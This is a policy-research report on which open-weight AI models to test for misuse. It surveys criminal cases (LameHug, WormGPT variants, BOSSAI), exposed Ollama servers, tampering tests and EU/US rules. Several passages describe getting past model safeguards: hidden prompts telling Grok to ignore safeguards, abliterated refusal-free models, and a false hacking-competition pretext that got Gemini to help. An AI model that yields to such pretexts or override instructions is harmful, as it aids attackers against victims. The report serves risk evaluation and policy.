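| Xanthorox chatbot | Gemini and other commercial products | Closed service | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Firm for Gemini, because Google found the accounts |
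| Extortion, ransomware and job fraud | Claude | Closed service | Infosecurity Magazine | Fairly firm, from the provider's own report |
| WormGPT sold by "keanu" | Grok | Closed service | Simonovich | Moderate, from the chatbot's answers |
| WormGPT sold by "xzin0vich" | Mixtral, possibly fine-tuned | Popular open model or a derivative of one | Simonovich | Fairly firm for the family, weak for the checkpoint |
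| LameHug malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Popular open model as released | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Firm, from the malware's code |
| PromptLock prototype | gpt-oss-20b | Popular open model as released | NYU Tandon | Firm, but not a crime |
| BOSSAI hacking campaign | Abliterated models run locally | Uncensored derivative | Acronis | Firm for the type of model, from the attacker's own systems |
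| Five malicious uploads | Supposedly uncensored models | Obscure checkpoint | ThreatRoundup | Firm, from the files |

These cases are too few to estimate what share of criminals use each kind of model, and four of the ten rows come from Google. The cases also differ greatly in how much harm they did. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and could not yet break into a victim's computer, whereas the BOSSAI attacker stole medical data.

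### Requests that look harmless

The LameHug malware is the clearest case of criminals using an open model exactly as its developer released it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a phishing campaign against government bodies. The emails carried the malware in a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document. Once running, the malware sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, received commands in reply and ran them on the victim's computer.

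According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian hacking group, with moderate confidence. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, attributes it to APT28 without that qualification. The model's identity is more certain than the attackers' because the malware's code contains the model's name.

The attackers did not need an uncensored model. The malware requested commands to list a computer's hardware and network settings and copy office documents into a folder. An IT administrator might request the same thing, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group makes the same point about HONESTCUE, which got Gemini to write code for downloading and running a file. That request would probably not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know it came from malware.

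Safeguard evaluations that use openly harmful requests can easily miss this kind of misuse, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also showed. For misuse like LameHug's, a tester would learn more from measuring how well the model writes such commands than how often it refuses.

LameHug used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access tokens, so the attackers got a 32-billion-parameter model without paying for a computer that could run it. This fits 10a Labs' finding that software developers choose uncensored models that are easy to install. A little-known derivative that no company hosts would have been more work to set up and, for requests this ordinary, no more useful.

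In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reported that the program ran gpt-oss-20b locally through Ollama to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied some of them and encrypted them.

Two days later ESET learned that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University had built the program to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack by itself. The program should not count as a case of misuse, but it shows that someone could build ransomware around gpt-oss-20b within weeks of the model's release.

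### What criminal chatbots run on

Sellers of criminal chatbots often claim to have built their own AI, but in the cases where someone checked, the service ran on an already well-known model.

The best-known brand is WormGPT, which appeared on an underground forum in June 2023. Its creator charged roughly €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation. According to Simonovich, WormGPT was based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published two years earlier. WormGPT closed in August 2023, on the day a journalist named its creator, but other sellers kept using the name.

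Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of these later services and used jailbreaks to find out which models they ran on. The one sold by a user called keanu replied that it ran on Grok, xAI's closed model. It seems to have been Grok with hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards. A chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is fairly weak evidence, because models sometimes get this wrong.

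The evidence about the other service, sold by xzin0vich, is stronger. In a hidden prompt, the seller instructed the chatbot not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and had little reason to do so unless the service used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as using two of its specialised sub-networks for each token.

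Even so, this identifies only the model family, not the specific checkpoint. Simonovich thinks the seller probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material, but the seller could also have used an existing uncensored derivative, such as one of the Dolphin versions of Mixtral. The service's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but a tester who wanted to examine the model behind it would not know which one to download.

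Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a custom, self-hosted model that protected users' privacy. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software, so customers' requests went to Google and other companies. Google concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead.

Google's conclusion may not hold for the whole market, because Google is much more likely to discover a service running on Gemini than one running on an obscure Llama derivative. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, says WormGPT-style services are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools.

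Lin and colleagues found much more variety on websites that offer AI models to the public. They went through seven directories of AI tools and identified 543 models behind 188 web applications. Of these models, 173 were uncensored, and they came from 98 open models. MythoMax was on about a third of the sites with uncensored models, but most of the 98 must have been on only one or two.

An evaluator who tested only the models named in news reports would have missed nearly all of these 98 models. Some of them are famous, because Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" broadly. Unlike WormGPT, many of the sites offer sexual role-play, some of it involving children, while others offer help with hacking. Role-play users care about writing style, and hobbyists make many small models with different styles, so it makes sense that role-play sites use a wider range of models than hackers do.

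Some criminals may not need a paid service. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own replacement for WormGPT. Anyone who follows this advice on their own computer doesn't depend on a seller who could expose them or an account that a company could close.

### An attacker who tried three kinds of model

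The BOSSAI campaign allows a rare comparison because the same attacker tried closed models, ordinary open models and uncensored ones. Acronis traced the campaign to one person in Taiwan who set up 12 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Some agents built and maintained the system, and others looked for weaknesses in the computers of hundreds of organisations in 11 countries.

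The attack succeeded against universities and emergency services. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the attacker collected data from organisations in three countries, while Acronis found targets in eleven.

Commercial models helped the attacker build the system but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese open models also refused, some with warnings about cybercrime law. The attacker then switched to abliterated models, which are modified to remove refusals, and ran them on local hardware. Acronis judged these less effective. They produced a lot of output and often made mistakes, which complicated the attacker's work. The agents were also instructed not to bother their owner. They skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as out of scope.

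This is the strongest evidence from these cases that uncensored derivatives add to the risk of misuse. The attacker wanted help that the original models would not give, and got it from modified copies. It is harder to judge how much the copies contributed to the successful break-ins, because the attacker also used open-source software for automated security testing.

The case also suggests that refusals offer some protection even when anyone can download a model that doesn't refuse. This attacker lost time because of them and ended up using a worse tool. Simple methods can defeat the safeguards of leading open models, but an attacker has to know those methods and bother to try them.

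A more persuasive attacker might not have needed the abliterated models. Several commercial models asked for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis points out that nobody knows how they would have responded to a forged letter of permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports a case in which a false explanation worked. Gemini refused to help a hacker with links to China until the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google strengthened Gemini's safeguards in response.

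Acronis's summary does not name the abliterated models. A tester could have predicted their abilities fairly well from tests of the parent model if a prolific maker such as huihui-ai had made them from a popular model, but less well if the attacker had chosen a fine-tune specialised for hacking.

The only obscure checkpoints in the table are five malicious "uncensored" models that the Malspark project found on Hugging Face in November 2026, and they harmed the people who downloaded them. The most popular, with 1,488 downloads, had "Huihui" in its name, apparently to benefit from huihui-ai's reputation.

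Malspark's headline counts more than 2,400 downloads as victims, which probably exaggerates the number of infections. ThreatRoundup explains that two of the five, which account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, contained no trigger for their hidden program until 26 November, the day before Malspark published its findings. People who downloaded them earlier got the malicious program but nothing in the file to start it. Measuring the parent models' hacking ability would not have revealed the danger in any of the five.

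### 175,000 open servers

Internet scans avoid one weakness of misuse reports, because they cover computers that no AI company controls. In January 2026, SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reported on a search for computers that run models through Ollama and accept requests from anyone. The security company ran the search with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. Ollama normally responds only to the computer it is installed on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

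The researchers found 175,108 of these hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters article in Carrier Management (2026). Far fewer were open at any one time. The scans recorded 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, accounted for 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found only 10,600 hosts, but that figure may come from a single scan, which would miss hosts that come and go.

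Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, whether SentinelOne counted hosts, observations or days online. About 23% of hosts had both Llama and Qwen2. 48% of hosts had at least one model in the compressed Q4_K_M format, and the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

These are roughly the models that academics test and hobbyists modify, while government institutes concentrate on much larger ones. But the scans rank model families, and a host running a little-known fine-tune of Llama presumably counts as a Llama host. The scans are therefore good evidence that a few families dominate, but not that a few checkpoints do.

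SentinelOne also found at least 201 hosts without safeguards, about 0.1% of the total. These hosts used standard system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, that told the model to be uncensored. The Reuters article says the researchers found hundreds of cases in which guardrails "were explicitly removed", which could suggest to readers that someone had altered the models. An instruction to ignore safeguards doesn't change the model's weights, and the model may still refuse.

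The figure of 201 is probably much too low as a count of hosts with uncensored models. The researchers could see the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models they observed. More importantly, an abliterated model is uncensored without being instructed to be, so a host running Dolphin with an ordinary system prompt, or none, would not be among the 201. A better estimate would require matching the model names on each host against a list of known uncensored models.

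Reuters also reports that 7.5% of the system prompts the researchers were able to read could enable harmful activity, which is about 2% of all the models they observed. A system prompt shows what someone set a model up to do, not whether anyone used it that way. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on whether people with something to hide are more careful about what they expose.

Most owners of these hosts probably just got a setting wrong, but criminals can still use their servers for free while the owners pay for the electricity. They have to use whatever models the owner installed, so the popularity of Llama, Qwen and Gemma among ordinary users determines what is available. This is a reason to test popular models, and the compressed copies that people actually run, even if more dangerous models exist.

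Some of the danger comes from the tools and data a model can reach, whether or not it refuses harmful requests. About 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or connecting to other software. If a company connects one of these models to its internal documents and leaves it open, an outsider could get confidential information just by asking for a summary. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told Reuters that the company's pre-release tests consider models that people host themselves, connect to tools and expose to the internet. Evaluations that only send harmful requests to an isolated model would not cover this risk.

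### Misuse that nobody sees

Companies that run closed models keep records of what their users do. Google could disable Xanthorox's accounts because they were on its own systems. Malware that uses Gemini has to include an access key and connect to Google's servers. When a criminal runs an open model on their own computer, the model's developer receives no requests and has no account to close.

Even a large difference in the number of reported cases can therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed services and another 1,000 run uncensored models privately. If investigators identify the model in 2% of the first group's cases and 0.1% of the second's, they will report 20 cases involving closed services and one involving an uncensored model, although both are equally common. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the rate for closed services is almost certainly higher.

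Evidence from criminals' own computers could help, because it doesn't rely on AI companies. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed requests that attackers had typed into AI tools, using records that Cisco's security researchers had collected from the attackers' machines. But the tools were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and the analysis is about AI in the cloud, so it can't be used to compare cloud services with models that attackers run themselves.

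Sometimes investigators can tell that an attacker used AI but not which model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals planned to use a previously unknown software flaw to get past two-factor authentication, the second check that many websites require after a password. The attack code had unusually thorough explanatory comments and an invented severity score, so Google was highly confident that the attackers had used a language model. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but could not identify which one it was. Tables of identified models leave out cases like this, where an obscure checkpoint would be hardest to detect.

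BOSSAI is known in such detail only because the attacker's whole system was open to inspection. A more careful attacker could have run the same abliterated models without anyone finding out. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who directs security research at SentinelOne, compares the use of open models outside the big platforms to an iceberg that the industry isn't properly accounting for.

Even so, there is some reason to think that many attackers prefer closed models. Google's May report describes hackers who go to considerable trouble to get anonymous access to the best commercial services. Some use software that registers new accounts automatically and cancels them straight away, and others combine many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. They could avoid this work, and the risk of being caught, by downloading an uncensored model for free, so they presumably think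 the commercial models are sufficiently better to be worth it.

This preference could weaken as open models get better. Google's report came out in May 2026, before the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are much better at hacking than earlier open models. The best open models still need expensive hardware, so an individual like the BOSSAI attacker may have to use weaker ones for some time. A well-funded group could more easily afford the hardware, and its use of such a model would be among the hardest for outsiders to detect.

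### Custom image models as the tool of abuse

A criminal who uses a modified text model could usually get the same help in other ways. LameHug's makers, for example, could have used almost any competent coding model. An image adapter trained on photographs of one person is much harder to replace, because it is made to reproduce that person's appearance. Making such an adapter for sexual images without the person's consent is already part of the abuse.

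Investigators of text-based crime have individual incidents but often don't know which model was used, whereas researchers who study deepfakes have tens of thousands of named models, many identifying the victim, but usually don't know what people did with them. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for non-consensual intimate images, scams and blackmail well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

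Download counts don't fill this gap, because one person may use a downloaded adapter to make thousands of pictures while another may never open the file. Someone who trains an adapter on photographs of a classmate also doesn't need to upload it, so counts of public models may miss some of the most harmful ones.

Bouchaud and Semenzin found that popular image-editing models can also undress people in pictures without a custom adapter. An evaluator can test a few of those models in an afternoon, but finding a privately trained adapter usually depends on someone reporting the pictures made with it or the police examining the maker's computer.

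## Theory and law: how to decide which models to test

An institute with a small budget would probably do best to test the most capable open models with their safeguards removed, and to spend what is left on a search for unusual derivatives. Testing the most widely used models makes more sense for common harms than for rare disasters, and random sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers. Lawmakers have mostly relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model, which leaves nearly all derivatives outside the law.

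### What one test is worth

A simple way to compare tests is to multiply three numbers:

value of a test = users exposed × additional chance of serious harm per user × chance that the result changes someone's action

If all serious harms are about the same size, and the changed action prevents the harm, the product is the average number of serious harms that one test prevents.

The second number covers only additional harm, which researchers call the marginal risk, because a criminal who can't use one model may get the same help from another. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a way to assess this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They start with a specific threat, ask how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They concluded that the research available at the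 time could not establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

Assessments of marginal risk can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each new model makes an attack 5% easier than the last one did, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the attack is 63% easier. Testers should therefore sometimes compare a model with what was available a year or two ago, not only with last month's best model.

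The table applies the formula to three imaginary models. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Users exposed | Additional chance of serious harm per user | Chance that the result changes an action | Harms prevented per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular small chat model | 2,000,000 | 1 in 50 million | 5% | 0.002 |
| New frontier open model | 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20% | 0.08 |
| Obscure uncensored copy | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0001 |

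On these assumptions, testing the frontier model is worth 40 times as much as testing the popular one and 800 times as much as testing the obscure copy. The copy's users may well be more likely to have bad intentions, but nearly all of them could download another uncensored model instead, so the copy adds little risk.

The ranking changes if the obscure copy can do something that no other open model can. Suppose its maker also trained it on research about pathogens, and the additional chance of serious harm is 1 in 100 per user. Testing it would prevent 0.1 harms on average, slightly more than testing the frontier model, even though it has only 100 users. But a tester can't tell which obscure copies have such an ability without testing them or at least finding out how their makers trained them.

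Whether a test result changes anything depends a lot on timing. Before release, a developer can delay the model or retrain it. After release, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, but a bad result can still lead a hub to remove the model, a company to choose another one, or defenders to repair their software sooner.

MacCarthy gives two replies to the argument that testing open models is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards. The first is that people can remove safety features from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. The second is that a government could ban an open model that failed its tests. The first reply is fairly weak, since a company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can refuse a customer or withdraw the service. The second is better, because most people get weights from a hub or run models on rented servers, and US law can reach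 Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and run, though it would not remove copies from foreign hubs, a limit MacCarthy acknowledges by calling for cooperation with China.

### The most used or the most capable?

The case for testing the most popular models is that their faults affect the most people. MacCarthy argues that ordinary use of open models, not just criminal misuse, creates foreseeable risks. A model that gives bad medical advice or writes insecure code does more damage with a million users than with a hundred. Criminals also use models that are popular and easy to install, as the makers of LameHug did when they chose Qwen.

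*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews what developers report about the safety of popular models. It covers the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a foundation model in 2025, and examines the documentation for each one's most downloaded model. Six of the ten mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, and only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. None described a way to trace copies or a staged release, in which a developer gives a few people access first. The developers may have done more than they reported, but a tester who chose models purely by popularity would still have plenty to find out.

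The main objection to choosing models by downloads is that the ranking mixes models that have little in common. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that some of the ten most-downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others, and they argue that such different models shouldn't be evaluated as one group. A tester can avoid much of this problem by ranking only models that could cause the harm in question, within each size class. Five of the same ten were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old, so even a plain ranking of text generators would include some important models.

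AISI and Özcan et al. both put capability first. Özcan et al. want developers to release advanced models openly only after showing that the risks are manageable, which would concentrate testing on the strongest models. Choosing by capability also gives governments time to prepare. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued that the capabilities of closed models are a good indicator of what open models will do later. An institute can therefore test a closed model for an early warning, then test the leading open models to find out when they pose the same danger.

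However, the most capable open models are often too large for criminals to run, although smaller models tend to match their capabilities within about a year. Testing a very large model therefore also helps predict what a home computer will be able to run. A bigger problem is that overall rankings can miss a model with one dangerous speciality. Separate rankings for biology and hacking would help with official releases, but not with derivatives that nobody has ranked.

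Capability is the better guide to which models to test if the aim is to prevent rare disasters, because a weak model can't help anyone design a pathogen, however many people download it. For common harms such as fraud or bad advice, how widely a model is used matters more. Most government institutes were set up to address national security and other severe risks, so their preference for capable models is reasonable, but consumer regulators or academics would have to test popular models for the more common harms.

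### One worst case for a whole family

Casper and colleagues argue that a realistic evaluation of an open model has to include tampering with it. Paskov and colleagues at RAND take a similar view and found that only one of 37 model families met all their standards. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent, but others also support the argument. Four of the first paper's authors work at AISI, although AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as released.

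The tester modifies a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measures how dangerous it is. If the tester does this well, no derivative should be much more dangerous, so one evaluation can stand for all of them. The users exposed in the formula are then everyone who uses any member of the family. For Granite 3.1, one evaluation would cover 147 checkpoints. Dombrowski and colleagues' safety-gap results support this approach, because removing refusals hardly changed what most models knew.

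A worst-case test also gives developers better incentives. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. Even safeguards designed to resist tampering have usually failed within several hundred steps of further training when outside researchers attacked them. A developer who expects a worst-case test has more reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering the data this way greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some studies, although OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss had little effect.

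A tester may fail to find the worst case, though. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging, quantization and other changes that can weaken safety. Each has its own settings, so nobody can try every combination, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Other people can also find improvements that the tester missed. For example, a worst-case test of Mistral 7B might have badly underestimated the family's abilities if it was run before the appearance of the obscure derivative that Kahana and colleagues found to be so good at mathematics.

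But the tester only needs a result at least as bad as what plausible attackers will achieve. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack on a well-defended model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $50 each, an institute could make 200 altered versions for $10,000, run a short test on all of them and fully evaluate the worst. It could also repeat this when someone publishes a better method. The cost would be much higher for a model with trillions of parameters, and for an attack that depends on data the tester can't get.

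The rule also requires testers to know which family a derivative belongs to, and many derivatives have no model card. Researchers can check whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights, which takes little compute for a single pair. Casper and colleagues point out that doing this for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and that current methods mostly can't handle merges or models trained on another model's output. Missing model cards are a minor problem for uncensored copies, whose makers usually advertise the parent's name, but a serious one when someone is trying to hide a model.

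### Sampling and screening the rest

Even thorough testing of the famous model families could miss a derivative that someone has made unusually dangerous. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an open problem and call for shared infrastructure to do it. The best argument for searching little-known models is that every other rule for choosing what to test depends on knowing in advance where the danger is.

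A random sample seems like the obvious way to start. About 2.53 million models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads in August 2026. Suppose an institute picks 300 of them at random, tests each one perfectly and finds no dangerous model. If a share p of all 2.53 million were dangerous, the chance of getting 300 safe ones in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

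After 300 clean results, the institute could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the models are dangerous. But with 2.53 million models, that means up to about 25,000 could still be dangerous. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models it examines, the upper limit doubles to about 50,000.

If 100 of the 2.53 million models were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 98.8% of the time. If only ten were dangerous, the institute would have to test about 655,000 models, a quarter of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a real case, Malspark found five malicious uploads among 3.27 million repositories because it could scan every file automatically. A random sample of 300 repositories would have had about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including any of the five.

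Random samples are much better for studying common problems. If 20% of public fine-tunes had lost some of their refusals, an estimate from a random sample of 300 would usually fall within 4.5 percentage points of the true share. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate, so even a modest random sample would improve on Han and Takahashi's eleven hand-picked derivatives.

An institute that instead screened all 2.53 million little-known models with a ten-question test like Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' would need 25.3 million answers, but loading the models would probably take longer than asking the questions. If each model needs five minutes on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour (both figures are invented), computing would cost about 17 cents per model, or $420,000 in total. A hundred processors would finish in about three months.

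Most of that money would be wasted, because most of the models don't generate text. If 22% do, as in MoClaw's list of popular models, 557,000 remain and the computing would cost about $93,000. The number of text generators may be lower, since Özcan and colleagues counted just over 200,000 on Hugging Face in July 2025. People would also have to check the models that the screen flags. If it wrongly flags 1% and an expert paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each, checking adds about $56,000, for a total of roughly $150,000.

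Suppose a full evaluation of a frontier model costs $50,000 and prevents 0.08 harms, as in the invented table. The screen would then be equally good value if it found two or three models as dangerous as the imaginary pathogen specialist. That bar is surprisingly low, so the screen is worth a trial. But ten questions about refusals would mostly identify ordinary uncensored models, thousands of which are already easy to find by name. Ten questions about skills might miss the one subject in which a model is unusually strong. The estimate also leaves out the engineers needed to run half a million uploads in different formats, many of them broken.

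A targeted search would probably work better. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. If a random sample of 300 of these contained no unusually dangerous models, that would limit the number in the group to about 33, instead of 25,000. An institute could also look for derivatives whose training data covers pathogens or hacking, give them a few questions on that subject and test the strongest further, much as Kahana and colleagues did with mathematics and programming. A targeted search would miss models whose makers deliberately hide what the models do.

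### What the law selects on

The European Union and California both start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while the US government's voluntary review starts from capability. None of these three schemes, the main ones in Europe and the United States, chooses models by downloads.

| Scheme | Selects on | Open-weight models | Derivatives outside it |
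|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Included | Nearly all that outsiders make |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Included | Nearly all that outsiders make |
| US voluntary review | State-of-the-art capability and national security risk | Reportedly excluded in August 2026, with a change under consideration | All, as far as is known |

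The difference between the two compute thresholds affects which models each law covers. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who has to follow them. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission raised the threshold for the lower level from 10²² operations in its draft to 10²³, and excluded models with a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might be. Even the lower level therefore applied to only a few hundred models.

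Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate them for systemic risks, which includes trying to make them misbehave. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* notes that the guidelines exempt open-source models from certain duties. Under the Act, this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

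The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and popularity can count towards that decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the criteria include the number of registered users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Counting registered users works well for a closed service with customer accounts but badly for open models, because most people who download one never register with its developer. Thousands of European companies could be running a small Qwen model without anyone being able to count them.

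Under the guidelines, the treatment of a derivative depends on who modified the model and how much compute they used. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, anyone other than the original developer who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to the modification. Fine-tuning by the original developer counts as part of the same model, however much compute it uses.

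Hardly any hobbyist could reach this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of text it trains on. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so someone who fine-tunes the whole model would need about 5 trillion tokens to use a third as much compute. A hobbyist who used 100 million tokens would be at one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Abliterating, merging or quantizing a model takes far less compute than that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify.

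The Commission has some discretion, because the underlying question is whether someone has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge describes this as a case-by-case assessment in which the one-third rule creates only a presumption. Making an uncensored copy of a very capable model takes little computing but arguably changes the systemic risk a great deal, so the Commission could try to apply the law to it. The Commission would then have to enforce the law against an anonymous volunteer, possibly outside Europe.

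Forcing every uploader to run a full evaluation would probably be unlawful in the EU, where regulators' demands must be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) divides this requirement into three tests. A measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary because nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and balanced so that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Requiring an evaluation of each of Granite 3.1's quantized copies would fail the necessity test if one worst-case evaluation of the parent model gave the same information. Requiring that worst-case evaluation from the developer of a highly capable model would be much easier to defend.

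California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and makes no exception for open weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. A developer has to count its own later fine-tuning towards the total. But someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law doesn't treat that person as a frontier developer. It also doesn't require the original developer to test copies that other people publish.

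In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review scheme under which developers could give the government early access to advanced models. The order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The threshold for inclusion is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so outsiders can't check which models qualify.

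Officials described the details of the White House's AI vetting scheme to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the scheme covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and allowed 30 days for a review before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed that it excluded open models.

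Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models to the scheme. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models with frontier-level capabilities. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the scheme on 10 September, so it is unclear whether open models are now included.

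Including them would have a limited effect as long as most of the leading open models are Chinese. A source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the US government, which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The government can still test Chinese models once their weights are public, as CAISI does, but it loses the chance to act before release. The scheme also reportedly doesn't cover models after their release, which is when outsiders make derivatives.

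Because the review is voluntary and its threshold is secret, officials have a lot of freedom in choosing which models to examine. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the government's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, have been reporting informally to a White House office, and that this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. There is no evidence that the arrangement has changed which models the centre tests. But the centre already tests Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions, and closer political control could lead it to choose models more for their nationality than for the danger they pose.
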